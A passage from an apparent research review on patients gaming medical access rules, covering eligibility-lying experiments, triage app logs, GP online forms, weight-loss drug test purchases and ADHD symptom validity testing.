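| Four | Similar | 25 | 14 |
| Two | Unequal | 24 | 5 |
| Four | Unequal | 24 | 1 |

When the weights were unequal, the best plan was to spend eight hours on the most important feature. On average, participants spent 2.1 hours too few on it when there were two features and 4.1 hours too few when there were four. In the hardest version, 18 of the 24 participants spent time on a LinkedIn profile, which was never worthwhile. They may have overestimated its weight or disliked leaving any feature untouched.

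*Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) cites work by Ebrahimi and colleagues as evidence that people depart substantially from the rational model. The experiment shows that publishing a rule's weights doesn't ensure people can use them. But the applicant was hypothetical, and people might take more care over their own treatment.

Mistakes like these can help or hurt the designer. Suppose that 40% of the people who exaggerate in the 1,000-applicant example choose the wrong symptoms and fall short of the cutoff. At a cutoff of 6, most of those who fall short are healthy, so the service's mistakes fall from 200 to 144. At a cutoff of 8, most are ill people who needed the extra points, so the service's mistakes rise from 60 to 82. Ebrahimi and colleagues show that the general result also depends on who falls short. In one of their simulations, even a designer who knew about people's misperceptions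 and adjusted the rule did worse than with fully rational applicants.

### False answers about eligibility

*Association Between Financial Incentives and Participant Deception About Study Eligibility* (Fernandez Lynch, Joffe and colleagues, 2019) tested lying directly, whereas neither of the previous experiments required anyone to lie. In a randomised experiment with a nationally representative sample of 2,275 American adults, the researchers offered people payment for an online survey that only some were eligible to take. They used a control group to estimate how many ineligible people lied to get in, and the estimates ranged from 10.5% to 22.8%, depending on the group.

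At least three-quarters of the people who could have gained from a false answer did not give one, although lying took almost no effort. Larger payments did not increase the share who lied. In the standard model they should, because a bigger benefit outweighs a bigger deterrent. Perhaps the payments were too similar to matter, or most people would not lie for any sum of that size.

These rates are well below 44%, the level at which a higher cutoff would be justified in the 1,000-applicant example if only healthy people gamed the model. However, patients may lie more or less often than survey-takers.

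### Instructed feigning

Psychologists have run many experiments in which volunteers fake an illness on a questionnaire, often to develop ways of detecting the faking. In *Public perceptions of adult ADHD*, researchers showed one group a short presentation on the benefits of being diagnosed with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). They then asked the group to answer questionnaires as if they had ADHD, and offered a prize for the most convincing performance. They compared this group with people who answered as themselves and with patients who had ADHD.

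The volunteers in *The Development of an Embedded Figures Test* read about similar benefits, including flexible deadlines and stimulant drugs. The researchers warned them against obvious exaggeration and promised a tablet computer to the best faker, but awarded it at random for ethical reasons. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Clever*, the imagined benefits were longer sick leave for depression and early retirement for a somatization disorder, which involves distressing physical symptoms.

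People can also fake some tests that don't rely on self-report, so a diagnostic service can't assume that such tests are safe from gaming. In *The Modified Stroop Task Is Susceptible to Feigning*, volunteers without symptoms first answered honestly, then returned about a week later and posed as a student with severe test anxiety. Besides filling in questionnaires, they named the colours of anxiety-related words as fast as they could, a task meant to reveal real anxiety through reaction times. The volunteers were able to fake anxiety on this task.

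These studies can show how well people fake but not how many would choose to, because the researchers told participants to fake. If 80% of participants passed a clinic's cutoff, that figure would estimate the share of people who could game the rule. *Differentiating Factitious from Malingered Symptomatology* comes somewhat closer to testing a free choice. The researchers gave volunteers a background story and a motive for seeing a student counsellor, and asked them to act as if the story were true without telling them to feign particular symptoms. However, the volunteers did not stand to gain or lose any care.

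### From volunteers to patients

The Kenyan experiment gives the best measurements of manipulation costs, but only for manipulation that requires real actions. Participants made the extra calls at the researchers' invitation, spending time and airtime. This is closer to drinking water before a weigh-in than to inventing a symptom. A false answer takes no effort, so the main deterrents are guilt, fear of being caught and the risk of getting the wrong treatment.

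Guilt is hard to measure and seems hard to increase. *Moral Reminders Do Not Reduce Symptom Over-Reporting Tendencies* describes a pilot study in which ten outpatients seeking ADHD treatment read a list of moral statements before reporting their symptoms and ten did not. The difference between the groups was not significant (p = 0.11), which is unsurprising with 20 people. In another study, signing a handout about honesty made no meaningful difference overall, though fewer of the patients interested in disability benefits failed a check for implausible symptoms. The paper's own larger test found that reminders did not work, so a request for honesty at the top of a triage form is unlikely to reduce exaggeration much. People who exaggerate may not think of it as lying, especially if they believe they need the appointment.

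The stakes are also very different. Average payments under the disclosed Kenyan rules were less than $4 a week, whereas relief from pain or fear can be worth far more. Fernandez Lynch and colleagues found no effect of larger payments, but a result based on the sums researchers offer for a survey is little evidence of how a person in pain would behave.

Differences in practice could have the opposite effect. The Kenyan participants faced a new challenge each week and saw what they earned, while a patient may fill in a form only once. In that respect patients resemble the participants who were not shown the rules, who mostly guessed wrong. But the effect of an answer about symptoms is easier to guess than the effect of a change in phone use. Many people would guess that chest pain gets a faster appointment than a cough, even though few would guess that sending fewer texts makes them look richer.

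A health service could not ethically copy the Kenyan method, because it would have to pay patients to misreport symptoms. It could instead ask people how they think others would respond. Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people, including 13 experts, to predict how Kenyans would react to various payments. The resulting cost estimates had a correlation of only 0.30 with those from the experiment. In simulations where the rules were disclosed, they still provided most of the improvement that the experimental estimates gave in predicting income, but none of it in predicting intelligence. Rough guesses about which answers are easy to fake may therefore be better than ignoring the problem, though not reliably.

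Some researchers have replaced human participants with language models. *How Strategic Agents Respond* (Xie, Rauch and Zhang, 2025) compares theoretical predictions with responses generated by such models. These responses may indicate what a chatbot would tell a patient who asked how to satisfy an access rule, but not whether the patient would follow the advice.

There appears to be no published randomised experiment on how real patients change what they report to a diagnostic model in use. A service could run one without paying anybody to lie, by randomly varying how much it tells patients about the model's rule and comparing their answers with the results of a later examination.

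## How patients behave with digital triage: usage logs, interviews and fieldwork

Einstein Conecta, an app from a private hospital in São Paulo, asks patients about their symptoms before they can see a doctor by video. Depending on their answers, it either puts them in a queue for a consultation or recommends going straight to an emergency department. Patients who dislike the result can start again with a different symptom, and many appear to do so, judging by the app's logs.

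### Second attempts in a Brazilian triage app

Accorsi, Moreira and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Navigation Behavior in a Symptom-Based Self-Triage Mobile App*, analysed the logs of 62,006 adults who used the app between May 2022 and December 2023. The app uses a decision tree rather than a fitted statistical model. Patients choose one of 17 pathways, such as headache or abdominal pain, and answer fixed questions that check for signs of danger. The designers made these checks cautious, and 59% of the 194,976 pathways that users started ended in a recommendation to go to an emergency department.

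Users started another pathway after 66% of these recommendations, but after only 9% of recommendations for a video consultation. Trying again took little effort, since the average first pathway lasted 71 seconds and 90% of pathways were one or two screens long. One user went through 63 pathways, which must have included many repeats.

The 66% and 9% are shares of pathways, although Accorsi and colleagues describe them as shares of users. The two denominators, 114,525 and 80,451, add up to the number of pathways, which is more than three times the number of users. A user who keeps trying therefore counts many times. Suppose the app sends ten people to an emergency department. Nine accept the advice, and the tenth keeps trying, getting the same recommendation 18 times before reaching a video consultation. Another pathway then follows 18 of the 27 emergency recommendations, or 67%, although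 only one person in ten tried again.

The real pattern was less extreme, since 63% of users started more than one pathway, though some of them were probably returning with a new illness. If everyone had used the app on a single occasion, 132,970 pathways would have led to another, but the reported percentages imply 82,828. The share of people who tried to get round an emergency recommendation is therefore unknown.

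If these users were gaming the app, they were understating their illness, whereas the healthy people in the 1,000-applicant example exaggerate to get a treatment meant for the ill. The benefit here is a video consultation, which the app withholds from people who seem too ill. The manipulation band consists of people with one or two worrying symptoms, and their best response is to leave those symptoms out. They might do so because a hospital is far away, their insurance won't cover the visit or they can't take time off work.

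Whether understating symptoms is dangerous depends on who does it. Suppose 1,000 people get an emergency recommendation, 200 of them really need it, and 660 end up in a video consultation instead. If those who need emergency care are as likely to do this as those who don't, video doctors will see 132 people who should be in hospital and 528 who have avoided an unnecessary trip. The doctors can still catch the dangerous cases, and in practice they sent about 14% of their patients on to an emergency department. But Accorsi and colleagues did not study health outcomes, so nobody knows how many people came to harm.

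The logs also did not record motives. A patient with both a headache and stomach pain can truthfully start with either, and may open the second pathway to check the first result. Only 9% of users ever went back a screen, which is how someone would change an answer within a pathway. The rest may have found it easier to start again or never wanted to change an answer. The 9% figure for users who continued after a video recommendation does not measure ordinary confusion either, because a confused patient who is already in the queue can leave the doctor to sort it out.

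### Emergency advice that people do not take

People resist emergency advice even when they have little reason to deceive the app that gives it. Symptomate is a free public website, unconnected to any health service, that recommends a level of care. In *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent*, Marecka, Nowicka and colleagues (2026) studied 116,890 completed sessions in which users chose between a conventional questionnaire and a chatbot built on a large language model. Both used the same medical software to produce the recommendation. Some users then reported what they planned to do.

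| Recommendation | Questionnaire users who meant to follow it | Chatbot users who meant to follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-care | 61.9% | 85.4% |
| Routine consultation | 32.3% | 28.5% |
| Consultation within 24 hours | 33.1% | 30.6% |
| Emergency department | 10.5% | 23.7% |
| Ambulance | 4.9% | 11.5% |

These figures come from the 6% of questionnaire users and 31% of chatbot users who answered a voluntary question, and the researchers have ties to Infermedica, the company that runs the website. The chatbot may also look better because of who dropped out, since 46% of people who started a chat quit before the recommendation, compared with 27% for the questionnaire. But very few people in either group intended to follow emergency advice. Some of the second attempts in São Paulo may likewise have come from people who did not believe the recommendation or did not want to go to hospital, and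 who would have stayed at home if the app had not let them try again.

Emergency advice by telephone seems to have more effect, although the studies cover different populations. In *Evaluation of the performance of telephone triage service*, about half of the patients advised to go to an emergency department went. In *Ease pediatric emergency department crowding in Switzerland with high-quality telephone triage*, 84% of the families who received this advice and gave feedback followed it. Only 23% of those advised to see a primary care doctor did so. Most of the others used telemedicine instead, and the rest went to the emergency department. Families often chose a different kind of care when one was available, even after speaking to a person.

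### Apps that change people's plans

Other studies found that users often change their plans after a digital assessment, usually towards less urgent care. Winn, Somai and colleagues (2019), in *Association of Use of Online Symptom Checkers With Patients' Plans*, analysed 158,083 sessions with Buoy, a free chatbot. The share of users who were unsure what care to seek fell from 34% before the session to 21% after it. Among those who had a plan both before and after, 32% switched to less urgent care, 4% switched to more urgent care and 65% kept the same level of urgency.

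Buoy's answer options may explain part of this shift. Users could select "self-treatment" or "watch and wait" only in the question after the session, so someone who had always meant to stay at home would seem to have lowered the level of care they planned to seek. The analysis also covered only the 12% of sessions in which people answered both questions, and it did not track what they did afterwards.

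*From Advice to Action* (Cotte, Lourenço and colleagues, 2026) followed up patients of CUF, a private health network in Portugal, who had used a symptom assessment from the company Ada Health. Of the 717 people whose first plan and later behaviour were known, only 41% did what they had originally planned. Before the assessment, 16% planned to see a primary care doctor, and 42% eventually saw one. Among 382 patients who did not go to an emergency department, a panel of doctors judged 30% of the original plans appropriate, compared with 64% of the care that patients actually sought.

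The advice itself may explain little of the move to primary care. Immediately after reading their reports, people were only slightly more likely to plan a primary care visit (20%, up from 18%), and they were also more likely to plan to see a specialist. The app showed links for booking care only after people had stated these updated plans, so most of the move to primary care came after the links appeared. Cotte and colleagues accept that they can't separate the effect of the advice from the effect of convenient booking. They also had no control group, and some people would have changed their minds anyway as their symptoms developed.

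The sample was far from typical, because CUF enrolled 1,470 of the 33,746 users it invited, and all 1,470 had agreed to share their report with a CUF doctor, which mainly appeals to people who want care there. Several of the researchers worked for Ada, including the one who ran the statistical analysis. Most of the others worked for CUF, whose statistician audited the results.

The Buoy and Ada studies show that many people take a digital assessment into account, but neither is a good test of gaming. Users of both tools could seek whatever care they liked afterwards, so they had little reason to give false answers to change the advice. For example, about three-quarters of the Portuguese participants were advised to seek primary care, yet 30% of those followed up saw a specialist.

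### Exaggerating to get an appointment

Patients in North West London would have had such a reason, because the Babylon app planned for the area could book them an appointment. The warning about gaming that helped end the plan came from a small group of patients who tested the symptom checker in six focus groups in September 2017. Board papers quoted by Pulse also record a concern from these sessions that people might use the app mainly because they believed it would get them an appointment faster. The local health bodies had hoped the app would reduce demand for GPs but decided this was unlikely.

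The Independent's *GP patients expected to overplay symptoms on NHS chatbot* reported that patients had admitted they would exaggerate their symptoms, but the board papers it quoted mention only a risk that some people would game the app. A spokesperson said that some participants "did indicate they would try and use the app" to see a GP sooner, which they could have done without exaggerating their symptoms. An earlier version of the board's report had also said that the scheme went to a full test, which Babylon denied. The people who predicted gaming had no appointment at stake. That prediction was also only part of the case against the app, because even honest users who came for a faster appointment would have added to demand.

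Patients have since described doing what the focus groups predicted. Atherton, Eccles and colleagues (2025), in *Access to general practice appointments and sustainable change*, interviewed 74 patients and 70 staff at eight English practices, most of which combined telephone booking with online forms. Some practices had stopped letting patients book far ahead because too many missed those appointments. This increased demand for urgent appointments, and some patients said they had exaggerated their symptoms to get one. The study does not report how many did. Its findings suggest that these practices caused some of the gaming themselves, because patients who could have waited two weeks had no honest way to book.

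Patients exaggerate symptoms even when no software is involved. *Non-urgent patients in emergency centres in Western Cape district health services* describes South African patients who complained of collapse, chest pain, palpitations or shortness of breath so that staff would give them a higher priority. Doctors would notice during the consultation that the complaint did not match the patient's condition, but usually found it easier to treat the patient than to argue. The patients were still seen sooner and lost nothing when they were caught.

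The same group of people may exaggerate for one purpose and understate for another. Dorata, Andersen and colleagues (2025), in *I wish they heard my story rather than my conditions*, interviewed 12 people aged 18 to 26 about mental health assessments in the UK. One man had scored himself 10 on every question because he thought lower scores would disqualify him from support. A woman had lied about how bad things were because she expected the truth to lead to a hospital admission. Other participants said they had stressed how severe their problems were because the questionnaires didn't capture what was wrong. One of them thought loneliness was her main difficulty, but there was no question about it.

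### Choosing words that a doctor will act on

When an online form sends a patient's own words to a doctor, the triage decision depends heavily on how the patient describes the problem. *Choreographing Triage* (Brenman, Spitters and colleagues, 2026) draws on about 600 hours of observation at three English GP practices between 2022 and 2024. In two practices, doctors triaged every request through a digital system. In the third, receptionists made most decisions and passed only complex or uncertain cases to a doctor. The study is therefore evidence of how patients adapt to a digital system in which staff assess requests, and only partly of how they adapt to an algorithm. One of the systems had an algorithmic element that asked a long series of questions and could send patients to an emergency department before anyone at the practice had seen the request.

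Patients told the researchers that they had learned to use phrases such as "severe mental illness" and "complex patient" to signal that their need was urgent or that they had to be seen in person. Others attached photographs. One ignored the questions and filled every box with demands, in capitals, to see someone.

The doctors also adapted, learning not to take alarming descriptions at face value. One interpreted a graphic message about vomiting blood as an attempt to find out whether a doctor would call back. Such doubt may be reasonable on average and still harm patients who tell the truth. Suppose 20 patients a month report vomiting blood and 18 of them are. If another 20 who are not vomiting blood learn that the phrase gets a quick call and start using it, only 18 of the 40 reports are true, and a doctor who responds more slowly as a result delays care for all 18. Honest patients may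 then need stronger language to get the same response, which increases the social burden that Milli and colleagues describe.

Doctors also changed how quickly they offered appointments to particular patients. In one practice, a woman was asking for care about twice a week. The triage doctor deliberately gave her a later appointment than the next free one, hoping she would learn to manage more by herself. A patient in her position probably doesn't know that she faces a different cutoff from everyone else.

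Patients could not reply to a decision through the same channel unless the doctor allowed it, but some found other ways to negotiate. At the reception desk, one man rejected a telephone appointment, and a receptionist arranged for the doctor to see him in person straight away. An older woman used several phone lines at eight in the morning to avoid the online questionnaire. At the practice where receptionists made most of the decisions, a man who spoke little English got help by repeating the name of a care coordinator from his home country, who had translated for him before. He could hardly have chosen the right phrases for an online form, so he resembles Hu and colleagues' high-cost group.

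Brenman and colleagues did not count how many patients used coded language, or test whether it worked. They also had no independent record of who was exaggerating. The doctor who suspected that the message about vomiting blood was a test could have been wrong.

### Not knowing what to write

Many patients don't understand online triage well enough to manipulate it. Turner, Morris and colleagues (2021), in *Unintended consequences of online consultations*, interviewed 19 patients and 18 staff at English practices shortly before the Covid-19 pandemic. Some patients struggled to describe their problem because they did not know who would read it. One woman thought for some time about how to make her request clear. Another missed being asked questions and prompted, as she would be in a conversation, which would have shown her that somebody had understood. All 19 patients were white British and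 most were middle-aged, so people with less fluent English may have had more trouble than the study found.

In the Swedish interviews for *Patients' Experiences With Using a Digital Platform for Chat-Based Consultation*, one person wondered how much to write "to be taken seriously". Several ended up in the wrong series of questions and had to log out and start again. In a log like the Brazilian one, such a restart would look the same as an attempt to get a different recommendation. THIS Institute's *How patients experienced an online GP consultation system* found that some English patients did not realise the system could lead to an appointment in person, while others thought it only booked such appointments. These two groups might answer the same question very differently without meaning to mislead.

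Even a patient's own doctors sometimes can't tell whether the patient misused a form by mistake or on purpose. After changes in October 2025 brought a surge of online requests to English practices, GPs told Pulse that patients were entering urgent symptoms, including rectal bleeding and severe vomiting, in boxes meant for administrative questions. The patients may have misunderstood the form or been avoiding a questionnaire that would have sent them elsewhere. The British Medical Association had asked the government to have such free-text boxes removed for safety. Removing them would stop urgent symptoms from going unread among administrative requests, but patients would lose a place to explain problems that the questions don't cover.

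An algorithm can also make patients look more ill than they meant to. Staff at one practice that Turner and colleagues studied said their tool flagged minor complaints as needing an appointment. It also raised a safeguarding alert for people who had reported feeling low in the middle of the night, some of whom did not want to be seen. Researchers who had only the tool's output might mistake these patients for people exaggerating to get an appointment.

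Follow-up questions can correct some of these errors. In *Patient safety practices in an innovative digital landscape*, Swedish triage staff said patients interpreted fixed questions in different ways, so the staff checked the answers in a video call and rephrased anything a patient seemed to have misunderstood. Software may do part of this work. Davies's *Patient Support* describes a pilot, under way in July 2026, in which the supplier Accurx uses AI to write extra questions based on what each patient has typed. This could help people who don't know which details matter. It might also make it harder to rehearse answers, though a patient who wants an appointment could treat the extra questions as hints about what to say.

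### Gaming, confusion and real need

People who need care can also game a rule. The young man who scored himself 10 on every question gamed the questionnaire whether or not he needed support. If he did need it, he resembles the 20 ill people just below the cutoff in the 1,000-applicant example, whose exaggeration corrects a mistake in the rule. Several of the accounts fit this description better than that of a healthy person trying to jump the queue. But interviewees have reason to present themselves as deserving, and people who took appointments they didn't need would be less likely to volunteer for an interview.

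The most likely explanation for the pattern in São Paulo is that many users wanted a video consultation and repeated the triage until they got one. Confusion alone can't easily explain it, because people who had picked the wrong pathway should sometimes have tried again after a video recommendation too, and they rarely did. It is much less certain that users gave false answers, since a patient can truthfully report a different complaint on another attempt.

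Nor can a service use this evidence to decide whether to raise a cutoff. That depends on what share of the manipulation band exaggerates, which none of the interview or observation studies estimates. For an app like Einstein Conecta, a designer who expected patients to understate their symptoms might make the danger checks stricter still. That would send more people to hospital unnecessarily and give more of them a reason to try again. The app already recommends emergency care often. By comparison, 21% of sessions with England's NHS 111 Online ended in an ambulance or emergency treatment recommendation in April 2024, according to *eHealth Literacy and the Use of NHS 111 Online Urgent Care Service*. (The 59% in São Paulo is not strictly comparable, because people who keep trying after an emergency recommendation add to it.)

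A service could instead let patients decline an emergency recommendation and ask for a call from a clinician. The clinician would see their original answers and could ask why they had declined. Patients who had misunderstood a question could correct their answer, and those with a good reason to avoid hospital could speak to a doctor without hiding their symptoms. The calls would take up clinicians' time, but the video doctors in São Paulo already see many of these patients, possibly without knowing what they first told the app.

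Researchers would need an experiment to distinguish patients who give false answers deliberately from those who misunderstand the questions. For example, they could make the questions clearer for a random half of patients. To count the patients who are gaming a triage tool, they would also need to know which answers are false. In test purchases of restricted drugs, researchers know which answers are false because they supply those answers themselves.

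## Healthy people seeking restricted drugs: test purchases and surveys

Weight-loss injections are the best-documented case of people seeking a drug they don't qualify for. Journalists and consumer groups in Britain have repeatedly bought them from online pharmacies by giving false information.

### The rule and who falls outside it

The injections, mainly semaglutide (sold as Wegovy) and tirzepatide (Mounjaro), imitate gut hormones that reduce appetite. Eligibility depends mostly on body mass index (BMI), which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Staying safe with online pharmacies* gives the usual threshold as 30, or 27 for people with a weight-related illness such as type 2 diabetes or high blood pressure. A person 1.65 metres tall qualifies at about 82 kg, or at 73.5 kg with high blood pressure. Someone of that height who weighs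 75 kg could appear to qualify by falsely reporting either high blood pressure or an extra 7 kg.

The National Health Service is much stricter. It offers Mounjaro to people with a BMI of at least 40 and four related illnesses, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NPA warns of ‘spiralling demand’ for NHS weight-loss medications*. Most people who use online pharmacies pay for the drug themselves, so the pharmacy has different incentives from the designer in the standard model. The designer wants correct decisions, but the pharmacy earns money on every sale, including sales to people it should have refused. The regulator also wants correct decisions, but it doesn't see the applications.

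The reported features are usually answers on a form about height, weight, illnesses and other medicines, often with photographs. Some pharmacies also ask for the details of the customer's GP or hold a video call.

People who don't need the drug still get its side effects. *Real-world, digital-first delivery of GLP-1 receptor agonist therapy in women* (Deanfield, Wong and colleagues, 2026) followed 8,127 women who started treatment through a British digital service. Within six months 63% reported a side effect and about 5% a severe one, although the researchers attributed no serious adverse events to treatment. Nearly all the women had obesity, and those weighed at six months had lost an average of 15.5% of their weight. A slim person takes the same risks without that benefit. The danger is probably greatest for people with eating disorders, who have a strong motive to get an appetite suppressant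 and little reason to mention their illness on a form. But someone with a BMI of 29 may benefit about as much as someone with a BMI of 30.

### False answers and edited photographs

The consumer organisation Which? first tested online pharmacies in 2024, when several let a buyer proceed with a false weight. Pharmacies have since tightened their weight checks, and many now ask for photographs that show the customer's body shape. In a later test, the buyer gave a real weight, in the overweight range, but falsely claimed to have high blood pressure and gave a fake GP address. Four of the ten pharmacies named in the results sent the drug without checking either claim. Another four refused a consultation without real GP details, and two asked for proof of high blood pressure.

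Some of the four pharmacies might have approved the buyer without the false claim. Voy told Which? that it prescribes to anybody with a BMI of 25 or more, with or without a related illness. MedExpress states on its website that it sometimes prescribes to people with a BMI between 25 and 30. Doctors may legally prescribe a drug outside the terms of its licence, and the buyer might have met these looser rules honestly. A second application to each pharmacy, giving the same weight but normal blood pressure, would have shown which approvals depended on the false claim.

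ITV News tested photographs instead. A reporter who did not meet the criteria edited pictures of herself to look heavier, and within a week three online pharmacies had approved them and supplied Mounjaro, according to Aesthetic Medicine's *Investigation reveals patients are using AI and editing tools* (2026). Other pharmacies asked for live video or a photograph beside a scale. ITV also spoke to a patient who was a UK size eight when she started the injections, and who said a pharmacy had accepted her edited picture. This is a real case of gaming, but only one, and journalists look for such people. The regulator later inspected the three pharmacies that had supplied the reporter. Two were not meeting all of its standards, and the third was still under investigation in January 2026.

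The rule in these tests consists of two BMI thresholds and a list of illnesses, rather than a diagnostic model fitted to data from past patients. A pharmacy may use software to apply the rule or to look for altered images, but the thresholds don't come from the pharmacy's data and won't change as customers adapt. The tests do suggest that manipulation takes little effort wherever a pharmacy accepts a form or a picture without further checks.

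False answers could still spoil data used later. If a woman who weighs 70 kg reports 82 kg to get the drug and then reports her true weight six months later, her record shows a loss of 15%, even if she never took the drug. That is about the average loss in the study by Deanfield and colleagues, which required participants to confirm their starting weight on a supervised video call. A researcher using records from a pharmacy without such a check could mistake the false weight loss for a treatment effect.

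### What the regulator found

The General Pharmaceutical Council (GPhC) regulates pharmacies in Great Britain. Its *Weight management medicines and services* (2026), published in April, analyses 77 inspection reports from 2024 and 2025 that mentioned weight-loss treatment. The reports covered both high-street and online pharmacies. Inspectors assessed each pharmacy against 26 standards, making 2,002 assessments in all, and recorded the standard as unmet or needing improvement in 106 (5.3%).

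That percentage understates the problem, because most of the 26 standards have little to do with prescribing safely. Inspectors found fault with how 49 of the 77 pharmacies (64%) identified and managed risks, and with how safely 30 (39%) ran their services. The failings included missing paperwork and poor follow-up as well as having no way to verify a customer's weight independently, so neither figure is the share of pharmacies that would accept a false weight. The sample may also overrepresent bad pharmacies, since an inspector has more reason to mention weight-loss drugs when something is wrong.

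The GPhC also received 1,307 concerns about these services over the two years, mostly from the public. Roughly 11% were about poor BMI checks. These complaints rose after February 2025, when new guidance made people more aware that pharmacies should be checking, so the rise doesn't show that gaming increased. The review used the concerns as people first reported them, without the results of any investigation.

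Some of the complaints suggest that sellers made gaming easier. One was about an online form listing the medicines that would rule a customer out. Such a list helps honest customers who may not recognise a drug by its type, but dishonest customers can also use it to see what to leave out. Other complaints accused pharmacies of using online forums to point out ways round eligibility checks or to promote sellers with weak checks. In the standard model, patients discover the rule themselves, but a seller that profits from each approval has a reason to teach it to them.

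### An eligible patient at 49 American websites

In July 2026 Chetty and colleagues published a larger test of American websites in the medical journal JAMA. Its results mean something different from those of the British tests because the researcher posed as a patient who met the criteria for treatment. George Washington University's *The Online GLP-1 Marketplace* (2026) describes this patient as a 28-year-old man with a BMI of 35, high blood pressure, high cholesterol, prediabetes and sleep apnoea. Of 49 websites, 45 issued a prescription and 34 sent the drug by post.

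The websites were right to approve the patient described, so the 45 prescriptions should not be counted as successful deceptions. The study tested whether the websites accept somebody who qualifies under the access rule, and a website that approved every application without reading it would have passed. To find out how many healthy people the same websites would accept, the researchers would have needed a second simulated patient who did not qualify.

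The study does show that many websites checked very little. AJMC's *Online GLP-1 Sellers Often Skip Clinician Oversight* (2026) reports that 13 of the 49 required a video visit and three a phone call. Only 27 asked about eating disorders. Nine asked for a photograph of the customer's whole body or of a scale, but issued a prescription after receiving one of the upper body. One reversed a clinician's refusal after the customer asked for a refund, which suggests that the seller put the sale ahead of the clinician's judgement.

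Of the four websites that didn't prescribe, two asked for blood tests and one found an existing prescription. The fourth approved the drug, then withdrew the approval because the photograph did not seem to match the reported weight. A check can evidently catch such a mismatch, but one case is too few to estimate how often it would.

### How many buyers are outside the criteria

Nobody appears to have measured how many people take GLP-1 drugs for weight loss without meeting the criteria. *Almost half of weight-loss drug users modify doses, finds survey*, in The Pharmaceutical Journal, reports that about 2.9% of 5,260 British adults surveyed in early 2025 had used one of these drugs for weight loss in the past year, or roughly 1.6 million people if the figure holds nationally. The paper on that survey, *Prevalence of use and interest in using glucagon-like peptide-1 receptor agonists*, had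 no data on height or weight and could not show how many users met the criteria.

*GLP-1 medications* (2026), a Finnish survey, found that 3.8% of people with a normal BMI were interested in using the drugs, compared with 37.8% of those with a BMI of at least 40. Even a low rate can produce many interested people when the group is large. In a town with 4,000 people of normal weight and 200 with a BMI of at least 40, those rates would give about 150 interested people in the first group and 75 in the second. But being interested doesn't mean being willing to lie to a pharmacy, and some people would lose interest on learning that they don't qualify.

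A regulator could estimate the number directly by weighing a random sample of approved customers. It would have to do this before their first injection, because afterwards a customer who had overstated their weight would look like one who had lost weight. Customers who had lied would be the most likely to refuse, so the estimate would need to allow for refusals.

### What patients keep from clinicians

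General surveys of honesty give much higher figures, but mostly for a different behaviour, withholding information. Levy, Scherer and colleagues asked two online samples of American adults whether they had ever avoided telling a clinician any of seven things (*Prevalence of and Factors Associated With Patient Nondisclosure of Medically Relevant Information*, 2018). In the first sample, 81% of 2,011 people said they had, compared with 61% of 2,499 people aged 50 or over in the second.

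| Ever avoided telling a clinician that they ... | First sample | Aged 50 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreed with a recommendation | 46% | 31% |
| Did not understand instructions | 32% | 24% |
| Had an unhealthy diet | 25% | 20% |
| Did not take a medicine as instructed | 23% | 18% |
| Did not exercise | 22% | 22% |
| Took a particular medicine | 15% | 10% |
| Took somebody else's prescription medicine | 14% | 9% |

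A diagnostic model would not normally use the two most common items as features. Most of the others involve hiding something unhealthy, whereas a person who wants a restricted drug usually has to look less healthy. People most often said they had kept quiet to avoid a lecture or being told that a habit was bad for them. Concealing a medicine comes closest to gaming an eligibility check, since some medicines rule a patient out, but respondents could not choose access to a treatment as a reason. The 81% also includes people who had kept quiet only once in their lives.

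Levy and colleagues found that people in worse health were somewhat more likely to have withheld information. A later, similar study, *Assessment of Patient Nondisclosures to Clinicians of Experiencing Imminent Threats*, asked about dangers such as abuse and suicidal thoughts and found the same pattern in one of its two samples. Withholding information may be a bigger problem for a triage model than exaggeration, because it makes some of the people at greatest risk look safe.

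The survey experiment by Fernandez Lynch and colleagues is still better evidence on lying to qualify for something, although the participants who lied did so for a small payment rather than a drug they would have to inject.

### Adults who seek an ADHD diagnosis

Clinicians who assess adults for ADHD have studied false reporting for longer than online pharmacies have. A diagnosis can bring extra time in exams, financial support or stimulant drugs. It depends heavily on what people say about themselves, and some widely used questionnaires, such as the Adult ADHD Self-Report Scale, have no way to detect feigned answers, according to *Malingering in ADHD behavioral rating scales*.

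Psychologists therefore use two kinds of validity test. A symptom validity test checks for complaints that people with the condition rarely make. A performance validity test is easier than it seems, so even people with a real impairment should pass. *Symptom and Performance Validity Measures in the Clinical Assessment of Adult ADHD* (Fuermaier, Hirsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the Amsterdam Short Term Memory Test, in which a person reads five related words, does a simple sum and then picks out the three words that appear again in a new list. A low score suggests that the person wasn't trying or was failing on purpose.

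Failure rates depend greatly on which test is used and how many failures are required. *Cognitive Underperformance in a Mixed Neuropsychiatric Sample* (Dong, Koerts and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier studies in which 15% to 49% of adults at ADHD assessments failed a single performance test. The rates were 9% to 27% when researchers required two failures. *Performance Validity Test Failure in the Clinical Population* (Roor, Peters and colleagues, 2023) pooled 47 studies of 6,484 patients with various conditions and found a failure rate of 16%. The rate was 17% in the four studies of ADHD assessments. In the pooled data, 25% of patients failed the Word Memory Test and 9% failed the Test of Memory Malingering.

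These failure rates don't measure how many people are gaming the tests, partly because some honest people fail. Roor and colleagues report that, on good tests, typically 69% of people who are not performing credibly fail and at least 90% of everyone else passes. The table applies these figures to 1,000 people at ADHD assessments, of whom 170 fail.

| Honest performers who pass | People not performing credibly | Of these, number who fail | Honest performers who fail | Share of failures that are false alarms |
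|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 119 | 82 | 88 | 52% |
| 95% | 188 | 129 | 41 | 24% |

A small change in the test's accuracy thus determines whether most people who fail are honest. Accuracy also affects how to interpret the review's most suggestive result. In four studies that excluded patients with something to gain, such as compensation, 10% failed, compared with 16% in the rest. Roor and colleagues plausibly attribute the gap to incentives, but a test that 90% of honest people pass would produce a 10% failure rate even if nobody faked. Two of the four studies also included patients with Parkinson's disease, who had a low failure rate across the review, so incentives may not explain the whole gap.

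Even when a test correctly shows that a person performed below their ability, it doesn't show why. The person may have been tired, distressed or uninterested, and Fuermaier and colleagues state that neither kind of test reveals the cause. Formal criteria for malingering, which means faking or exaggerating for gain, require more than a failed test. *Prevalence of symptom exaggeration among North American independent medical evaluation examinees* describes one widely used set, which requires a substantial external incentive and behaviour that a psychiatric, neurological or developmental condition does not fully explain. The second requirement is hard to apply to ADHD, since poor attention could itself lower a score. The highest failure rates that Dong and colleagues cite, 32% and 49%, come from adults whom clinicians had diagnosed with ADHD, so either the clinicians had diagnosed many people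 who were faking or the test was failing many who did have the disorder.

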